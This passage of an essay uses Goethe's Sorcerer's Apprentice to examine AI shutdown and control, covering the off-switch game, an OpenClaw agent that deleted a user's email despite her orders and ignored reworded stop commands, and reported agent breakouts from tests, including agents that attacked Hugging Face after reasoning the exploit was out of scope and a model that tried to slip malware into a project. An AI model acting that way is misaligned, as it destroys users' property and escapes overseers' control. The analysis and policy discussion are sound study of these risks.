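Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later got further by changing the problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the machine is unsure what its operator wants and treats the operator's use of the switch as information. Suppose the broom estimates a 90% chance that Mickey would welcome another bucket, worth 1 point to him, and a 10% chance that it would do damage worth −5. Pouring without waiting for him has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the broom lets him decide, and he switches it off whenever the bucket would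 do damage, the expected value is 0.9. A working switch therefore adds 0.5, which gives the broom a good reason to repair a broken one.

The advantage depends on the broom being unsure whether Mickey wants the water. If it is certain that he does, the button is worth nothing to it, and if he sometimes presses the button by mistake, the broom would be better off without it. A broom that was certain but wrong would therefore see no value in the button just when Mickey most needed it.

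In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Elliott Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to pursue their goals well for however long they ran, without preferring longer or shorter runs. The agents learned to do so, but a grid world is much simpler than an office computer.

All these proposals concern machines whose scores or training rewards a designer can specify. There are also much more ordinary reasons an agent can ignore an order to stop.

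### The inbox and the word "stop"

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

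Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked for weeks, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent reaches the limit, the software condenses the earlier text, a step called compaction. The condensed text left out Yue's instruction to wait but kept the task of clearing the inbox.

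She wrote "do not do that" from her phone, then tried other wordings that included "stop", but the deletions continued. Finally, she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

Accounts differ on how much email Yue lost. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages were lost, and a professor Ahmed quotes says the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails. All these accounts rest on Yue's posts and screenshots.

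OpenClaw did have a stopping word, "stop". Someone on X told Yue that sending it by itself would have aborted whatever the agent was doing. PC Gamer (2026) noted that her screenshots show variations on the word but never the word alone. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from around the same time, shows that the program had until then recognised "/stop" and six plain words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to match, so "stop" would work but "please stop" would not. Any other message went to the model to interpret as part of the conversation. It isn't certain which version Yue was running, but her experience fits the one before this change.

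Soon afterwards, a test release from OpenClaw (2026) accepted many more phrases as commands to stop, including "please stop" and "stop openclaw", in several languages and with any number of exclamation marks. It also accepted the exact words "do not do that", although the earlier code change had included a test to make sure that this phrase would not stop the agent. The release notes don't mention Yue, but her message is the most likely reason for the reversal.

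The phrases work only if the user sends them alone. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also explains that users should end a background process the agent has started by asking the agent to run the command that kills it, which works only if the agent complies.

Goethe's apprentice has the same trouble when he simply orders the broom to stop. Yue's messages failed to stop the agent, but they don't seem to have made things worse, as the hatchet did. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent was protecting a score, as Soares's broom would. A lost instruction and a phrase missing from a list are enough to explain what the agent did.

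After the deletions, the agent apologised and said it would save Yue's rule in a file that compaction doesn't touch. This would make the agent less likely to forget the rule, but the PocketOS agent had access to its written rules and still broke them. Some commenters suggested that Yue should set a second OpenClaw to watch the first. A second agent with the same kind of memory could lose its instructions in the same way, leaving her with two agents to stop.

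Killing the processes was as blunt a remedy as the hatchet, but it worked because those processes were carrying out the task. It also helped that the agent was running on a single computer, close enough for Yue to run to.

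## What the apprentice did not know

Summer Yue knew how to end her agent's processes, but Goethe's apprentice does not know how to stop the broom. On one reading of the poem, his whole fault is that he practises a craft he has only half learned, so the remedy would be to finish learning it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Mastering a process means being able to start it, foresee what it will do, steer it and stop it. People often learn these four abilities at different times, and someone can lack any one of them while having the other three.

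In Lucian's version, Eucrates knows that all he lacks is a way to stop the spell. Wiener's factory owner, who ends up with a glut of bottles, lacks only foresight. Sañjīva in the Jātaka also needed foresight most, since the tiger killed him before he could have used a counter-charm.

A person can also lack only the ability to steer. A beginner on skis can set off, see where the slope leads and stop by sitting down, often days before she can turn. A programmer who has forgotten a system's exact commands may be unable to start anything, yet still understand what a colleague's program will do, correct it and shut it down. Being unable to start does the least harm, because nothing happens until somebody else starts the program.

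Goethe's apprentice has only the first of the four. He has learned a sequence of words without learning why it works. Similarly, a cook can bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does, but won't know what to change when a cake collapses.

The apprentice also overestimates how much he knows. If he had tried to turn the broom back before giving it the water pot, he would have discovered, before the house flooded, that he did not know how.

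### The Wizard Book

*Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook by Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman with Julie Sussman (MIT Press, 1984), contains a version of the story in which this kind of ignorance is a normal stage of training. Programmers call it the Wizard Book, after the wizard on its jacket. According to its *Preface to the First Edition*, MIT required the course that used it for every student majoring in electrical engineering or computer science.

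In the opening chapter, Abelson and Sussman compare a computational process to a sorcerer's idea of a spirit. Nobody can see or touch it, but it can answer questions, pay out money at a bank or control a robot arm. They write that "We conjure the spirits of the computer with our spells", meaning programs, and that novices, like the sorcerer's apprentice, have to learn to anticipate what their conjuring will do. A correctly working computer executes a program exactly, so even a small error can have complicated results.

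A simple example (not from the textbook) shows what they mean. Suppose a beginner wants a program to count up from 0 in threes and stop when it gets to 10. He tells it to keep adding 3 until the total equals 10. The total goes 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, and the program runs for ever because the total has passed 10 without equalling it. He knows how to start the program and can stop it by closing the window, but he lacks the habit of working through the steps beforehand, which would have led him to write "until the total is at least 10".

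Abelson and Sussman describe what a master software engineer can do, and the course is meant to bring beginners to that level rather than warn them off computers. Masters can be reasonably sure that a program will do what they intend, and can picture its behaviour in advance. They also arrange their programs so that an unforeseen problem does not become a catastrophe, and they can find and fix the fault afterwards. Building in modules helps because they can replace or repair each part separately.

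This is a more modest idea of mastery than Goethe's sorcerer suggests. The engineer expects surprises and prepares for them. He doesn't have to understand everything, since according to the preface, students should know what they don't need to understand at a given moment. Most drivers, for example, can stop at a red light without being able to explain the chemistry of brake fluid.

Abelson and Sussman could recommend learning by practice partly because practice was fairly safe. They wrote that learning to program is much less dangerous than learning sorcery because the programmer's spirits are "conveniently contained in a secure way". But they added that a small bug in a design program can bring down an aeroplane or a dam.

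Containment is less reliable with AI agents. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a commentary published in August 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy institute, argues that Goethe's poem captures the current state of AI alignment. Its main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had also reported breakouts. In one of ten cases documented by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get malware into an open-source project by manipulating its maintainers. The failures involved experts' own test environments, so a learner can hardly count on a safer one.

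In his essay *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, the programmer who writes as PragDave compares an AI prompt to the spell and the developer to the apprentice. He turns the textbook's advice into a rule that developers should never have an AI write code they couldn't have written themselves. He argues that developers who don't understand the code can't tell whether it is correct, fits the company's other systems or can be maintained.

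The rule is stricter than those reasons require, because they only show that people should be able to judge code. People can often judge work they could not have produced, as when an editor spots a hole in a plot she would never have invented. PragDave is more convincing when he says that this judgement comes from doing the work. If so, an assistant that does the work may keep its users from acquiring it.

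### Learning with the broom's help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this on 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half to work without one.

Everyone began with a short warm-up exercise without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. One was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and the other was a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. The assistant was a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to the person's code and would write the full solution to both tasks if asked. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could. Afterwards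 everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

The quiz covered finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out writing code because an AI query or a web search easily fixes syntax errors. In the ballad's terms, the quiz tested the knowledge a person needs to foresee what the broom will do and correct it, rather than the ability to start it. Shen and Tamkin regard that knowledge as necessary for supervising AI.

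The people who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen held a fellowship and Tamkin works. The gap was widest on finding errors. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter fewer marks, though Shen and Tamkin call the reduction 17%. If the assistant had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred.

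The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people asked as many as 15 questions or spent over 30% of the available time composing them. Shen and Tamkin think the other group scored higher because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them alone.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of these, people kept thinking for themselves, for instance by asking for explanations, and average scores ran from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they ran from 24% to 39%. InfoQ (2026) presents this as a stark divide between people who asked conceptual questions and people who delegated the coding. But there were only 26 people, or about four per pattern, and they chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been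 the people who would have learned most anyway.

Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the two main groups at random, so the comparison between those groups doesn't have that weakness. But everyone was learning something new in one sitting, so the result is weak evidence about whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, or whether the gap would still be there a month later. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the study appeared. A better assistant might save more time, but it might also leave the learner with even less to work out.

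Other experiments suggest the same, with similar caveats. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles in three phases and offered AI help only in the second. People used the help more when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse afterward without it, though again they chose whether to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments in which unassisted ability often stays flat or falls, and the result depends heavily on how the AI and the learner interact. The review does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because nobody has measured learning at that scale.

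Training can still be the remedy for half-knowledge, then, but a learner who hands the whole task to the tool is skipping the training.

### Who keeps the apprentice ignorant?

Training also requires a teacher who is willing to pass on the whole craft. The scholar Jack Zipes thinks the famous versions of the story distract us from asking whether the master is willing. His anthology *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* contains more than fifty tales, from antiquity to the present, which he divides into two traditions. The "humiliated apprentices," among whom he counts Goethe's, bungle the magic and submit to authority, while the "rebellious apprentices" learn the craft and turn it against the master.

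Most people who know *Fantasia* don't know the stories in which the apprentice rebels. Folklorists catalogue them as tale type ATU 325, "The Magician and His Pupil", and Maria Tatar quotes Zipes's outline of the plot in *Jack Zipes’s THE SORCERER’S APPRENTICE* (2017). A poor father apprentices his son to a magician for a year or three. The son comes home in secret to tell his parents how to recognise him, and once free he can change his shape and knows as much magic as his master. The magician imprisons him in revenge, but the apprentice escapes by cunning and magic, and the magician chases him. In the version the Brothers Grimm published in 1819, the chase ends when the magician has become a rooster and the apprentice, as a fox, bites off his head.

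This apprentice is in danger because he has learned the whole craft and the master doesn't want a rival.

Compared with that story, Zipes argues, Goethe's and Disney's versions teach obedience. He thinks the message of *Fantasia* is that the young must obey all-powerful elders, and that they will bring chaos into the world if they use their mentors' knowledge before the mentors have finished shaping them. In a passage from *The Enchanted Screen* reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, he describes films in which everybody has a fixed role and the heroes seem born to lead, applauded by those who serve them. He also remarks that Disney divided his staff into departments that worked as if serving a conveyor belt.

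Zipes borrows part of his theory from the psychoanalyst Elisabeth Young-Bruehl, who used the word "childism" for a prejudice that treats children as immature beings whom adults own and may use for their own needs. On this view, the magic in the tales stands for the knowledge that would let young people change their own lives, which adults keep from them. Zipes (2015), in *The Master-Slave Dialectic in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice"*, also draws on the philosopher Hegel, who described how a master comes to depend on his slave while the slave gains skill and a sense of himself through work. This account fits the pupil in ATU 325, who acquires the master's powers by serving him, but it fits Goethe's ballad poorly. The ballad applies Hegel's word for the slave, *Knecht*, to the broom, which works harder than anyone but learns nothing.

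Zipes's challenge is strongest where the master has clearly withheld something. Pancrates kept his spells from Eucrates, and Sañjīva's teacher left out the counter-charm, so both masters were partly responsible for the ignorance their pupils suffered for. *Fantasia*, in which the sorcerer glares at his apprentice and swats him, also fits.

In Goethe's poem, we never learn whether the master refused to teach the apprentice the word that stops the broom. At the end, the master gives the command aloud in front of the apprentice, which suggests he may not have been keeping it secret. But he doesn't offer to teach it either.

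The best reply to Zipes is that some restrictions protect bystanders, whoever else gains from them. A driving test keeps many young people off the road and gives driving instructors a living, but it also protects pedestrians. The stranger on the gym's waitlist and the customers of PocketOS's car-rental firms had no part in any struggle between masters and pupils. The Grimms' tale unintentionally illustrates this, because its hero's father has apprenticed him to learn thieving. A reader can enjoy his victory over the magician, but the people he goes on to rob might have been safer if he had learned less.

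The reply doesn't justify every restriction, and it doesn't obviously justify the one in the poem, where only the master's house floods. Goethe's master reserves the magic for himself, whereas a driving test admits anyone who can pass it. The pupil in ATU 325 would pass a test of skill, so only a rule like the master's could keep him out. To tell which kind of rule they face, people can ask whether an outsider could ever qualify and whether the insiders had to take the same test.

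The same argument applies to any proposal to let only approved companies build the most powerful AI models. Such a rule would shield those companies from competitors, but it would protect the public only if the approved companies can control their models better than the newcomers it excludes. It is therefore important to know how well the current builders understand their models.

### What the builders admit

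Writers who apply the ballad to AI disagree about who is the sorcerer and who is the apprentice. *The AIs Are No Longer Science Fiction* casts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, as the old wizard. It then quotes his Nobel banquet speech, in which he said of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Goethe's sorcerer would not have said that, because he can stop the broom. Karlson (2026), in *Why AI Needs Limits*, an essay on the religion website Patheos, casts all of us as the apprentice, because we construct AI agents without knowing how to control them.

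People inside the industry have made remarks that support Karlson, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected several in *Behind the Curtain* in September. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, told them that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that auditing models is "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will need new techniques, such as looking inside the models. Every leading laboratory now has a team that tries to do this. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a large set of tools for the purpose, which it called a microscope, to help researchers find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state.

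Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. This is a different admission from those on the list, though writers could easily add it. Altman was talking about what AI will do to the world, and people can understand a machine thoroughly without knowing its effects on the world, as the inventors of the car presumably did. He was also previewing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and such a warning promotes the product to customers as powerful.

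How much the other admissions matter depends on what "understand" means. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a university talk in which a physicist asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI works, then said that nobody does, because AIs are "black boxes". Henry objects that this confuses being unable to see inside a model with being unable to interpret what is there. Someone who only exchanges text with a model can't see inside it. Anyone who holds its weights, the numbers set during training, can read its internal state layer by layer but will have difficulty interpreting it. Henry points out that nobody calls a worm with 302 neurons a black box, although biologists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

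Henry is right about the distinction, but it is less reassuring than the worm example suggests, because AI systems, unlike the worm, can be put in charge of a database. Control depends on whether developers understand these systems well enough to predict, steer and stop them, and developers are better at some of these than at others.

They can start a model, and they can usually stop one running on their own computers if they notice the need. They can also steer models to a considerable degree, as the wide spread in Gray Swan's cheating rates suggests. They are weakest at foresight. Engineers ordinarily test a product to learn how it will behave later, but Henry accepts that passing any number of tests proves little if a model can recognise a test and act differently in it. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, adds that models may be getting safer while also getting harder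 to monitor. If so, the builders are getting better at steering models but losing some of their ability to check the results.

Karlson's comparison understates developers' control, which is a good deal greater than that of a boy shouting at a broom. But it also understates how much they don't know. The apprentice was copying a procedure that the sorcerer understood, and he could in principle have asked for the missing word. Developers devised the training themselves, and nobody else can tell them what they don't know about the result.

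They also lack the engineer's usual way of coping with partial ignorance. Abelson and Sussman's masters could leave much of a program unexamined at any moment because they had built it from parts and could open the right one when something broke. Nobody assembles a language model's abilities that way, so there may be no separate part to open. After the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators could read what one agent had written as it worked. It wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so they should continue. The apprentice never learned that much about the broom. But the investigators had so much of this material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

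## Whether there is a master to call

Goethe's apprentice is lucky that someone who understands the magic is within earshot. He calls, and the master arrives at once and stops the brooms with a six-line speech. Nothing the apprentice tried had worked, and the brooms showed no sign of tiring, so without the master the water would presumably have kept rising.

Several writers who apply the ballad to technology think there is no master to call. Marx and Engels had already described a sorcerer with no master above him. The companies that build AI admit they only partly understand it.

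### Harari's objection to the rescue

Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, sets out the argument in most detail. It pairs Goethe's ballad with the Greek myth of Phaethon, who insists on driving the chariot of his father, the sun god. Phaethon loses control of the horses and scorches the earth until Zeus kills him with a thunderbolt. The lesson Harari takes from the apprentice is "never summon powers you cannot control". He thinks people have already ignored it by upsetting the climate and creating billions of drones, chatbots and other "algorithmic spirits" that may escape their control.

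The lesson doesn't help anyone who has already summoned the spirits. Harari writes that the two stories offer such people nothing to do except wait for a god or a sorcerer, and he calls this message extremely dangerous because it encourages people to give up responsibility. He adds that humans invented gods and sorcerers, just as they invented brooms and algorithms. In his view, people were creating powerful things with unintended consequences long before the steam engine, starting with religion, whose prophets promised love and joy but sometimes brought bloodshed.

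Harari also thinks the stories are wrong to trace the trouble to human character. In both, one person gains enormous power and misuses it out of pride or greed. He argues that no one becomes powerful alone, because power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. Character also can't be the whole explanation, since people are capable of love and humility too, and most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths. He asks why societies entrust power to their worst members.

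He answers that shared fictions hold large networks of people together. Even kind and wise members make bad decisions when they receive bad information. "Our problem, then, is a network problem," he writes. He does not expect lies to make such networks collapse, since the Axis powers came close to winning the Second World War.

Harari's lesson, never to summon powers you can't control, goes further than the poem, where the master reserves the spirits for his own use. The lesson wouldn't have helped the apprentice either, because he believed he could control the broom. People often discover what they can control only by trying, and somebody who followed the rule strictly could never learn to ride a horse. More useful advice for the apprentice would be to start with something that would do little harm if he lost control of it, such as a broom carrying a thimble instead of a bucket.

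Pride and greed also fit Phaethon better than the apprentice. The apprentice is certainly proud, but it is hard to call him greedy when he says on the broom's second trip that he has enough water.

The fact that sorcerers are human inventions can also support the opposite conclusion. People invented fire brigades too, and nobody gives up responsibility by calling one. A town is irresponsible if it relies on a fire brigade but has never paid for an engine. Harari's own proposal is that people should build institutions able to restrain AI, which in the poem would mean training the sorcerer before the flood.

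Harari's claim about cooperation is a convincing account of how people acquire power. Anyone who uses an AI agent relies on the work of thousands of engineers and the writing of millions of other people. But one person can direct the result alone, as the man with the gym booking did, and somebody has to act to stop it. Knight Capital had plenty of skilled people cooperating, but nobody had told them clearly when to disconnect the router. Harari gives good reasons not to expect a master to turn up, but a network still has to appoint somebody to do the master's job.

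### A creator with nobody above him

An article in The Conversation, written for the 200th anniversary of Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), compares the novel with Goethe's poem and considers which writer foretold our fate. Goethe's sorcerer returns and stops what his apprentice started, but no one rescues Victor Frankenstein, who brings a creature to life and cannot stop it from committing a series of murders.

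In Goethe's poem, the master puts things right by using the same magic more skilfully. The article connects this with the belief that more technology can repair whatever harm technology does, which environmentalists call ecomodernism. It presents *Frankenstein* as a call for precaution, because Victor comes to regret his ambition and warns others against it. It also describes inventors who have turned against their own work. Justin Rosenstein, who invented Facebook's "like" button, deleted the app from his phone. Jennifer Doudna, a main developer of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, has had nightmares in which Hitler asks her to explain it.

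Goethe's ending gives ecomodernists less support than the article suggests. The master stops the flood with a word he knew before the apprentice touched the broom, whereas anyone who expects a future technology to undo the damage from a present one is relying on a remedy that nobody has found yet.

Unlike the apprentice, Victor has no expert to call, because he made the discovery himself and kept it secret. AI developers have none either, but they can cut the power to a model in their own data centre, while Victor's creature could run away across the ice.

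The anthropologist Bruno Latour, whom the article discusses, thought Victor's real fault was abandoning the creature instead of teaching it how to behave. On this view, the maker has to stay and look after what he has made, and nobody should need to call a master. The article describes OpenAI as Elon Musk's initiative for safer AI and presents it as closer to what Latour wanted. OpenAI did keep testing and training its models, but in 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face from inside its tests. Latour's advice may still be right, but a maker can follow it and lose control anyway.

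### The kill-switch dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, some people who build AI began asking others to restrain them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people in the field earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

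Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

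Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, raised the idea of requiring a kill switch in a BBC interview published on 14 September. *Anthropic's Jack Clark* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interviewer asked whether Anthropic could pull the plug on its systems. Clark replied that most laboratories have ways to do this and that Anthropic has systems in place. He then asked whether companies should have to have a kill switch and whether a third party should be able to verify it, and said that society "might want to eventually pass rules around" this. The story spread as a demand for a mandatory switch, but Clark's remarks were much more tentative.

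Three months earlier, Clark had told the BBC that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", as ThePrint reported. His two remarks are consistent because a kill switch stops a system that is already running, while a brake would slow every company's work on the next one. Much of the argument that followed treated a kill switch and a brake as the same thing.

Verification matters for the kill switch because a stop command can fail when somebody needs it. Summer Yue's agent had one, but it probably worked only when the word was sent by itself. An outside tester who tried a few ordinary phrases might have found the problem before she had to run to her computer.

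President Trump answered the technology executives on the day the interview appeared. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was responding to general calls for government oversight from Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, not to Clark's question about a switch. Trump argued that limits on AI would please only China, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

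Trump was in effect offering himself as the sorcerer. The government evidently had some power to intervene, since it had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But Goethe's master can stop the brooms because he knows the magic, while a president depends on other people to tell him that something has gone wrong and how to stop it. His successor may also be less strong or less smart.

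One possible answer to his question about the executives' motives is that strict rules suit a company that is already ahead. When Amodei called for tougher regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Another possible answer, compatible with the first, is that each company would accept a limit as long as its rivals had to accept it too.

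The White House later moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated similar steps across the industry.

### Who would feel obliged to use it

Willy De Backer (2026) thinks the whole debate misses the question of who would act. In his essay *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, published the day after Trump's posts, he accepts Clark's statement that the switch exists. He argues that nobody in AI has forgotten the stopping word, but that it is "held privately by the people who would lose most by speaking it". When he wrote about Goethe's ballad the year before, he was worried about the brooms rather than the apprentice, who worries him now.

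De Backer found nothing in Amodei's September essay that would stop a company. Under its plan, evaluators would report, companies would coordinate, and governments would mediate and relax competition law so that rivals could agree to slow down. A real pause comes up once, as the least likely of four possible agreements with China. De Backer also objects that the plan depends on America keeping a large lead over authoritarian countries, and therefore on widening it. To him, getting further ahead in order to slow down is like the apprentice reaching for the axe.

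The comparison with the axe doesn't fit part of the plan. Amodei wants to widen the lead partly by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models, which would hold others back without making American models more powerful. De Backer is more convincing when he points out that a lead also takes chips, power stations and water, which somebody has to build or supply.

He also overlooks an earlier proposal. In a June essay, Amodei argued that outside parties should test new models, and that if a model presents unacceptable risks, "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment", as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. The proposal would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests and no one was asking for permission to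 release them.

A company has a strong reason to stop a system that is damaging the company itself, so De Backer goes too far in the subtitle by claiming that nobody in AI will "ever" feel obliged to use the switch. Knight Capital would gladly have disconnected its router at 9:31 if its managers had understood what was happening. The incentive is weaker when the damage falls on other people.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a company estimates that one of its running systems has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and expects to pay for a tenth of any damage. Stopping the system for a month to investigate would cost the company $50 million.

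| Who decides | Expected loss from leaving it on | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, counting only what it would pay | 1% × $1 billion = $10 million | $50 million | Leave it on |
| Somebody who counts all the damage | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | $50 million | Stop it |

The managers in this example understand the danger and know the word that would stop the system, but they don't say it. If a law made the company pay for all the damage, they would face the second calculation and stop the system. But the law would work only up to the amount the company could pay. A firm worth $2 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so it would count an expected loss of at most $20 million and leave the system on.

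Liability also does little to slow the race to build the next model. On NPR, Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but each loses customers if it slows down alone. Goethe's weaver Susanne faced the same problem. Harari's argument is strongest here, because a modest and sensible chief executive would face the same choice as an arrogant one.

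Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's position in November leaves the decisive judgement with the company. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He may well mean it, but his promise depends on the company, like the apprentice, noticing the danger in time.

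### Whether an institution could do the master's job

Two members of the US Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, had proposed an answer to De Backer's question before he asked it. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

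The bill would take the decision away from the people who would lose most by making it, so it would no longer matter much whether they felt obliged to make it. It is not yet law, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, who had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats in January.

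Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would pull an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Deciding what to shut off is difficult because many customers use a popular model at once. An order to shut down the whole model would stop a hospital's software along with the agents causing the trouble, while an order against those agents alone requires someone to identify them. Developers also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded to their own computers.

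The department would also have to learn about the emergency. OpenAI's agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them, and even an official with a perfect switch would have had no reason to use it before then.

In deciding who should be able to shut down a model, the official's motives matter as well as the company's. The Associated Press describes an uncomfortable relationship between Anthropic and the Trump administration, in which the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk. A government with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. Goethe's master keeps the spirits for his own purpose, and nobody in the poem can ask him what it is, but a law can require an official to give reasons and let a court review them. Because that review takes time, a sensible law would probably let the official shut down the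 model before the court reviews the decision.

The states have gone further than Congress in passing laws, but not in providing an off switch. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They too must publish safety frameworks, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

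None of these duties requires a company to obey an official's order to halt a system. Companies must disclose, report and submit to audits. In New York, they risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

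Disclosure is still useful, because people can't stop what they don't know about. If an incident report reaches an official within three days, other companies may hear of a fault before it appears in their own systems. But the report comes after the flood has started, and the company is still the only one that can stop it.

Institutions are also slow, whereas Goethe's master comes as soon as the apprentice calls. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The dates in the state laws support his point. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm able to take over the internet could exist within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027). The first Illinois audits are due after that.

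An institution can avoid this problem by giving people authority in advance and placing them where they will see trouble. Amodei models his embedded evaluators on bank supervisors, whom regulators sometimes station among a bank's own staff. When those supervisors find something wrong, they don't have to wait for a new law, because they work for an authority that can already intervene and, in the worst case, help close the bank. The evaluators at Anthropic work inside the company and have access, but no authority behind them can order it to stop.

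## How far the parable can be trusted as a guide

At most, the poem describes one way people might lose control of powerful tools. It isn't evidence of how often they do, because Goethe chose to flood the house and could just as easily have let the apprentice remember the word to stop the broom.

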